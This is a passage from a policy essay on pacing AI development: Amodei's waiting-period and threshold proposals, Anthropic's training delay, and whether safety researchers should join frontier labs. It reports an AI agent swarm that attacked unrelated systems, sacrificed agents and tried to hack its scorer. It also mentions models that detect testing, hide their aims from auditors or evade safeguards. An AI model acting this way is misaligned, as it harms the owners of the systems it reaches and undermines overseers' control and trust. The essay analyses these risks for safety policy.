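By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The swarm also tried to hack the program that scored its work. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same aims could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

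The forecast is his own, and a lot depends on whether defenders improve as fast as attackers. But the incident is good evidence for part of the learning argument, because a system too weak to cause a catastrophe visibly misbehaved, and the head of a rival company changed what he was asking governments to do. It is worse evidence that one company can be relied on to be the careful one. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company disclosed in its prospectus incidents in which four AI models reached external systems during security tests.

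He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, who could check whether it was keeping to any agreed pace. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
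- The United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be verified.

In his November essay, he turned these steps into principles for American law. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company would have to assess risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, instead of waiting until release. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a release or even a training run. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It also couldn't train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

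Unlike voluntary promises, these rules would let someone other than the developer say no. They would also remove the excuse that a rival is going ahead, at least when the rival is American.

### What a waiting period would do

The required wait is the newest of the ideas. Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). During Anthropic's wait, staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research that would make later models more capable.

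A wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can carry on with the old one. If the new model would make research g times as fast, a wait of W days sets the work back by W × (1 − 1/g) days:

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent faster | 2.3 days | 12.5 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 37.5 days |
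| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 67.5 days |

So a wait slows research only a little while each model is a modest improvement, but slows it more when a model would greatly speed up research. It also limits how often AI can improve itself. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year in which each model helps build the next, and a 90-day wait allows only four. A company might get around the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a much stronger model, so regulators would have to add them up.

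How people use the wait also matters. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. In five to seven days they improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 percent. Two weeks would be long enough for two such projects in sequence, or a great many in parallel. But if the new model is doing the safety research, people have to trust it before they have finished checking whether it is trustworthy.

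OpenAI proposed limiting how capable AI may become, instead of how quickly one model may help build the next. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but only after developers had shown that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal is closer to a stopping condition than Amodei's wait, which ends whether or not the safety problems have been solved.

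The difficulty is measuring capability. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that companies could game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, whose gains barely show up in perplexity. Amodei's capability thresholds would face much the same problem. Anthropic gave up its own fixed thresholds partly because it couldn't tell when a model had passed them.

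### What Anthropic did at its own threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and on 10 November the company said it had met that threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold covers either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or a doubling of the pace of progress. A doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic may act on an observed or expected doubling, and this time it relied on what it expected from future models.

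Acting on forecasts makes sense, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration in research only after the research is done. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. When METR saw the private version, it calculated that the company's figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. But a company that waited for an undisputed 2.0 would probably have recognised the change months late. The weakness is that outsiders can't check the forecasts, which were among the evidence that Anthropic had METR redact.

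Meeting the threshold didn't require a pause. At that point, Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for signs of sabotage by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research and regular alignment audits. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that neither malicious insiders nor even a major state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. This is one of the recommendations Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

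Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced more than the policy required (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, adopted the 14-day wait, and began moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. Amodei said no incident had caused the pretraining delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

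The threshold finding may not have caused the delay either. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, two weeks before it said it had met the threshold. The episode therefore shows that a company can choose to slow down somewhat in the middle of a close race, but not that a written threshold made it do so. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had recently begun trading, rose about 8 percent that morning. One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

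Those six weeks are also far longer than the delay that the 14-day wait is likely to cause at present. But they can't slow the whole field by much, because rivals are so close behind. Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from the safety work Anthropic does in that time, and from rivals or governments that follow its example.

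Parekh reports that Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise. After February this is at least candid, but outsiders have no more assurance than before about what the company will do the next time a delay means losing its lead.

### Objections from both directions

On 18 November, before Amodei announced these steps, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point out that in February Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the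 computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The accusation accurately describes Anthropic, which has the top-ranked public model and says that AI is speeding up its research. But the company's rationale depends only on being safer than whoever would take its place, not on being safe in absolute terms. A company can be more careful than all its rivals and still run a risk that no regulator would accept in another industry. The accusation is strongest against people who treat Anthropic's reputation as proof that its models are safe. It is weaker as an argument that the world would be better off without the company, because that depends on what its rivals would do.

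David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected from the other side, calling the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term means that a powerful company is getting the government to write rules that favour it. His objection has some merit. A rule that makes every company wait tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and in September Amodei himself presented coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

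Other parts of the plan weaken the charge. Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt, and waiting periods would hurt the company with the strongest model most. As Mowshowitz notes, Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The rules could still help Anthropic, but they could also reduce the danger.

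It is unclear whether Congress will pass anything like this. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. The prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. But Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House could still resist a bill.

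### Plan A

Kokotajlo calls his alternative to racing Plan A. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used the same name in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) for a world with enough political will for a strong international agreement. The agreement would mostly end the race and let countries slow AI development over perhaps ten years while investing heavily in safety and security. In Greenblatt's Plan C, governments do little, and the leading company uses much of its few months' lead to make its AI safe.

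Anthropic's six-week delay is a small piece of Plan C. Amodei's proposed law would go further, but he hopes to gain a year or two, not ten, and he rejects a general pause. Under Plan A, the size of any one company's lead would matter much less, since nobody would have to finish first to be safe. Plan A would also remove much of the case for adding another careful developer, because the agreement would restrain careless ones directly.

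Such an agreement would be hard to reach because the United States and China would each have to believe that the other was complying. If it broke down, it would also leave an overhang, unless countries had let capability rise in small steps throughout, in which case Plan A would be a very slow form of pacing. A careful developer can work for the agreement and build in the meantime. But if it lobbies only for measures that let it continue at close to its present speed, it makes Plan A less likely.

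### Whether pacing contradicts the reasons for building

Slowing down nearly contradicts the purpose of a developer that builds AGI in order to win. If whoever is first decides the outcome, every week of delay gives a careless rival a better chance, so slowing down makes sense only with a lead to spare. For a developer that builds in order to learn from weaker systems, slowing down serves the original purpose, now that there are models worth studying. A developer that builds in order to influence its rivals can also slow down without contradicting its purpose, as long as it stays close enough to the front that they care what it does.

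Amodei's position mixes these reasons. He insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a reason to win, but he also wants to slow down. He can hold both views while the American lead is large enough. According to Parekh, Amodei says this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, but in September he hoped that slowing down would buy an extra year or two. Unless China slowed down too, the lead would run out by the end of the first year of that delay, and perhaps well before. So his plan depends on an understanding with China or on export controls that widen the lead. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast either country builds AI.

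A shorter delay would fit within a nine-month lead. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 75-day wait would shorten the lead by about 37 days per generation, so the lead would last about seven generations. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to think safe AI impossible doesn't depend on what rivals do. He can make it and still refuse to pause alone for other reasons, because a developer that can't make its own AI safe has no safer example to set and only adds to the danger. But he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. It might be audits repeatedly missing misaligned models that Anthropic's researchers built as tests, or stronger models finding new ways around safeguards faster than people can repair them. Until the company names such evidence, outsiders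 can't tell how close it is to stopping.

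## Whether a safety researcher should work for such a developer

A researcher can leave a company that won't say what evidence would make it stop. But whether to work for a company is a different question from whether it should exist. A researcher who thinks Anthropic makes the race worse might still join, because the company will build strong models either way and those models need better audits. Another researcher might be glad that Anthropic exists but do more good elsewhere, because it already has plenty of similar applicants.

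### What one researcher changes

If the researcher takes the job, their work may make the company's models safer. It may also make the models more capable or easier to sell, and a respected safety researcher lends the company some of their good name. If they turn the job down, somebody else probably does it, and they do something useful elsewhere. The net benefit of joining is therefore roughly

own safety work − replacement's safety work − extra harm − best alternative,

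where extra harm means whatever the researcher adds to the company's capabilities and reputation beyond what the replacement would have added. Some invented scores show how the answer can change:

| The researcher's situation | Own safety work | Replacement's safety work | Extra harm | Best alternative | Net benefit of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on a popular problem | 10 | 8 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
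| Works on a problem that other applicants avoid | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | +4 |
| Same problem, but the results also help sell the models | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −1 |
| Same problem, but with a very good job offer outside | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 | −1 |

All four would do equally good safety work at the company, but only one of them should join. The formula slightly understates the value of joining, because the applicant who misses out on the job may do something useful elsewhere.

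If a safety researcher turns down a job, the company may fill it with someone from its own capabilities staff. In his July 2025 conversation with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that companies generally want at least someone doing good safety work, so when their safety staff leave, they move people over from capabilities. Suppose a company wants 50 people on safety. If ten outsiders join, it can keep ten more of its own staff on capabilities, which speeds up that research while the safety team stays the same size. The outsiders then help only if they are better at safety than the people they displace. Karnofsky raised this as a worry about joining a company one distrusts, but it could happen at a careful company too.

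The replacement may be an AI model rather than a person. In the experiment described earlier, Anthropic's models made far more progress on an open safety problem than two human researchers did in a similar time. If that becomes normal, a researcher will add less by running experiments and more by choosing which questions to ask and judging whether to believe the answers.

### What the industry will neglect

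How much a replacement would achieve also depends on the takeoff. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, a forum post from 2022, argues that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it did that year, so people who worry about existential risks, such as human extinction, would do most of the alignment research. In a gradual takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies assign many of their own staff to work on them. A researcher who worries about existential risks should then try to predict which parts of the problem the industry will miss, and work on those.

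The post describes this as a strange collaboration across time with the more numerous researchers who will later have to align powerful systems, and who may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Choosing a project therefore requires predicting what will be obvious to whom, and when. One example is debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. According to the post, developers will try simple versions of debate anyway, just as they will naturally use their existing models to help check the answers of new ones, although debate once seemed like an idea that only people obsessed with alignment would have. The alignment researchers' contribution was to work out how far such methods could go.

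This prediction has held up fairly well. Developers now routinely use AI to monitor and audit other AI. In a gradual takeoff, a safety researcher who improves the checks that the next product needs anyway will probably add little, even if the work is excellent. They are more likely to add something by working on faults that customers can't see, such as a model that hides its aims from its auditors, or on protections that mainly benefit people who aren't customers.

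Which work is neglected also differs between companies. Anthropic employs many people to look for hidden misalignment, so one more may add less there than at a company with a small safety team. Predictions about which work will be useful can also go wrong quickly. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding alignment papers to a model's training data so that it could help with alignment research. Most now think developers should filter such papers out, because a model may learn from them how to act like a malicious AI or which safeguards to expect.

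In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says that his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. That is probably long enough to work on something the company hasn't yet noticed it needs, but it leaves some problems of much stronger systems to others.

### Reasons to work inside

Karnofsky's case for joining a frontier company begins with work that only such a company can do, because it requires the company's training data and internal systems. Besides making safeguards cheap enough for rivals to copy, he suggests finding and removing cases where training accidentally rewarded a model for cheating, lying or seeking power. He also wants companies to track what their AI does internally and to stop anyone from planting secret loyalties in it.

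Karnofsky doesn't think everyone who works on AI safety should join Anthropic, though. He told 80,000 Hours that a nonprofit can offer neutrality, but that he couldn't have, because people would rightly have seen him as partial to his wife's company wherever he worked. This was a good reason for him to join, but it applies to few other researchers. Someone with no ties to an AI company would lose credibility as a neutral party by joining one.

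His rough rule for people choosing between companies is that eight or nine in ten talented safety researchers should join the most responsible one they can think of. They will probably do better work among like-minded colleagues, and the company gains a recruiting advantage that its rivals may try to match. The other one or two can join a company where few people care about safety and push for the improvements that are easiest for the company to make. He has the impression that people who tried this were more often disappointed.

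Karnofsky's rule gives no guidance on how many people should work outside companies, and it depends on people being able to tell which company is the most responsible. Shah trusts Google's public statements more than those of Anthropic or OpenAI because Google is wary of promising anything it may not do. He thought the language in Anthropic's first safety framework was too strong, and said so before the company dropped its commitment to pause. A careful researcher could therefore apply Karnofsky's rule and choose Google.

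Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it, though he doesn't think it is the most likely outcome. He expects developers to train models on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. A model that learned to cheat on such tasks would, by default, aim for a high score at the end of them, which doesn't require taking over the world. He admits that the cheating might generalise to longer-term aims. He also isn't much reassured by how well today's models behave, because the problems that first worried him concern systems that people can no longer follow.

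Wiblin, who interviewed Shah in December 2025, reports that Shah thinks implementing safety work among a company's competing constraints is harder than figuring out what work to do. If Shah is right, that is one of the better reasons to work at the developer. An outside researcher can publish a method, but somebody at the company has to find the computing power for it and persuade the people in charge of the next release to wait for the results.

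Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is far more worried than Shah and has also stayed there. When his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over the danger from AI, Hubinger publicly agreed with him. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clear they were on track to get one.

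Hubinger can consistently hold this view and keep his job, because his choice depends on how his leaving would change the risk, not on the total risk. If the risk is 10 percent while he stays and would be 10.01 percent if he left, he should stay. If it would fall to 9.99 percent, he should leave. Shah and Hubinger can therefore disagree greatly about the danger and both be right to stay, or both be wrong. A high estimate matters because it makes a mistake in either direction more harmful. Hubinger's admission also limits what he can claim about his work. He can say that Anthropic is a good place to look for a plan for aligning superintelligence, but not that he is helping to carry one out.

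### Reasons to leave

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that many safety researchers feel trapped. If their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He thinks even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but he doubts that the political will for this can develop while people outside the companies can't see what is happening at the frontier, where a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

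The worry that less conscientious people would take over the work is weaker for an individual than for a company. If Anthropic closed, its customers and some of its staff would go to rivals with different standards. If one person leaves Anthropic's safety team, Anthropic chooses the replacement, probably from people who also applied because they care about safety. The replacement may be less able, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be less conscientious.

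Benton gave up some access for independence. How good a trade this is depends partly on the companies, since they decide how much METR can see and what it has to redact. But METR's staff can publicly disagree with Anthropic without contradicting their own employer. Shah also favours outside evaluators, because they can learn a company's practices in detail without sharing its staff's biases.

If Shah had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be working on scorecards like AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on how well they guard against the most severe risks. One person runs it, perhaps half-time. The replacement term in the formula above is small for a job like this, because hardly anyone else is doing it. Shah isn't sure the scorecard is useful yet, but he hopes companies might compete for better scores on one they accepted as fair.

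Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published a letter in October to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. In it, he urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, including far better information and resources. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because these efforts can conflict with making the next model easier to ship.

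In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to build AI that is safe by design and doesn't scheme against people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero gives some researchers a better alternative to working for an AGI developer. How much better depends on whether its approach works and whether anyone uses it while the companies advance quickly. Bengio isn't a neutral adviser, since he writes that LawZero is short of people like his readers.

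Some people leave because they can't do the work they came for. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who left in February, described constant pressure on the safety team to "set aside what matters most". If this is typical, the researcher's own safety work would be worth much less than the job description suggests. His account and Karnofsky's more favourable one each come from one person, and an applicant can check both by asking former members of the team they would join.

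Coxon's decision to leave was simpler because he worked on pretraining. Most of his work made models more capable, so Anthropic lost little or no safety research when he left. In *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he says he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but thought a company under pressure to race would have to do so. By his account, models now routinely detect when somebody is testing them.

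Coxon's resignation post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that it left readers frightened without telling them what to do. That is a reasonable criticism of the post, but it does little to show that he was wrong to resign, because he could be right to stop building something dangerous without knowing how to stop everyone else. His warning was also harder to dismiss because people who had stayed confirmed it, and nobody inside could have done so if everyone who agreed with him had already left. Besides Hubinger, Nolan (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

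### "The race is happening, so I should make my part safe"

Before he left, Coxon talked to many colleagues, and most agreed that the industry's course was risky. He told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese republished, that they stayed because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation". They had accepted that the race was happening, and thought the best they could do was to concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible.

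Safety researchers who join such a developer are right that one person can't stop the race. As the comparison of developers showed, even a whole company's departure might not delay AGI by much. But if they count their own effect on safety, they can't treat their effect on the race as zero. Suppose 1,000 equally productive people work on a company's capabilities. If one leaves and nobody replaces them, the company loses about 0.1 percent of its progress, or nine hours a year. One member of a 200-person safety team also makes a small contribution, half a percent of the company's safety work. When the stakes are this high, either contribution could matter. Someone whose job is to make models more capable speeds up the company by those nine hours and does none of the safety work, however conscientious they are.

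Making one's own part safe is also a modest aim. A researcher can design an excellent audit for a model that the company then releases too early, and having the audit may even help the company justify the release. Whether the work can change what the company does matters more. If no possible result would lead the company to delay a release or change the training, the researcher's part may be safe and still make no difference.

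The argument also compares staying only with giving up, but a researcher who leaves might take a job at METR, in government or at a nonprofit. A researcher who could do a lot of good in one of those jobs could reasonably leave even while accepting that the race is happening.

The fatalism is least convincing when many colleagues share it. Karnofsky argued that he could infer almost nothing about what rival companies would do from his own decision to drop out, because they don't reason as he does. But Coxon's colleagues did reason alike, so if each of them keeps quiet because they think one voice wouldn't matter, their situation is much closer to littering, which Karnofsky distinguishes from the AI race. They could act together, as the employees who signed the July letter on pacing did.

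Collective pressure from staff can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop AGI. Staff could ask for what Benton wants from the companies, such as stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, or independent checks on whether a company follows its own safety framework. If Amodei is right that companies change their practices to attract recruits, they should also change them to keep their current staff. A group that would leave together if such a demand were refused has much more influence than one person who resigns, and more than a group that has decided to stay whatever happens.

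### Sound reasons and convenient ones

A researcher with a well-paid job at a frontier company has an obvious reason to find these arguments for staying persuasive. Bengio says he played down his colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would deal with it in time. He changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out. He says he wanted to keep doing work he loved, so even a researcher who turned down a large salary could be biased in the same way.

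A financial stake in the developer makes this problem worse. When Wiblin raised the Karnofsky family's stake in Anthropic, which he put at tens, possibly hundreds, of millions of dollars, Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said that he didn't care about money but nobody had to believe him, and that people should judge his arguments on their merits. Ordinary employees can have a lot at stake too. Before Anthropic's shares began trading, Nolan reported that the company might be worth almost $2 trillion. At that price, an employee who held 0.001% of it would have about $20 million, and a safety finding that cut the share price by a tenth would cost them about $2 million.

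The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to plan for this when he took a job helping to design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his equity lose its value, and admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. A commenter asked why he took equity at all, since he might have to judge whether further training or deployment was safe. Anthropic won't let its outside evaluators own shares in the company, and the reason for that rule applies just as well to an employee who makes the same sort of judgement.

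A researcher can give up equity more easily than loyalty to the company. Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Employees who hear every day that their rivals are reckless will probably overestimate how much worse the world would be without their own company.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so the hope of getting rich from Anthropic clearly didn't decide the matter for him, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Benton similarly defends Hubinger by pointing out that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. This is good evidence that Hubinger's fear is sincere, but not that he is right to stay, since someone can be sincerely afraid and still overrate their own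 usefulness. Giving up money doesn't prove that a decision to leave was sound either, because public attention and relief from guilt can also tempt people to leave.

People can't inspect their own motives very reliably, so it is more useful for a researcher to look for evidence that would be different if their reason for taking the job were merely convenient. One way is to write down, on taking the job, what would make them leave, and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI. Karnofsky named a condition of this kind for a company. If he were running one whose AI could do unlimited harm, and he saw concrete signs that it wanted to, he would stop developing it. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask what a pause could achieve. A researcher can adopt a similar but more specific condition for leaving. If they soften it each time events come close to meeting it, they are probably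 staying for some other reason.

Results are a second kind of evidence. After a year, someone who stays to influence the company should be able to list decisions that went differently because of them, such as a delayed release, a repeated training run, or the publication of an embarrassing finding. The list should leave out anything the company would have done anyway. An empty list after one year may be bad luck, but after three years it suggests that they had no influence.

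Researchers can also ask whether they would accept their own argument from someone at a rival. A person at Anthropic who thinks OpenAI's safety staff are lending respectability to a reckless company should be able to explain how their own situation differs. Karnofsky advises judging a company by many of its actions rather than a single promise. This helps if the researcher picks the actions before looking at how the two companies compare on them.

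When the options still look about equally good, Karnofsky recommends choosing the job where one would thrive. This is sensible because people work better at things they enjoy and the estimates are very rough. But the advice also makes it easy to rationalize a choice, since the job with the best pay and the most interesting models will often feel like the best fit. It works best for choosing between jobs that the researcher would still consider if they all paid the same.
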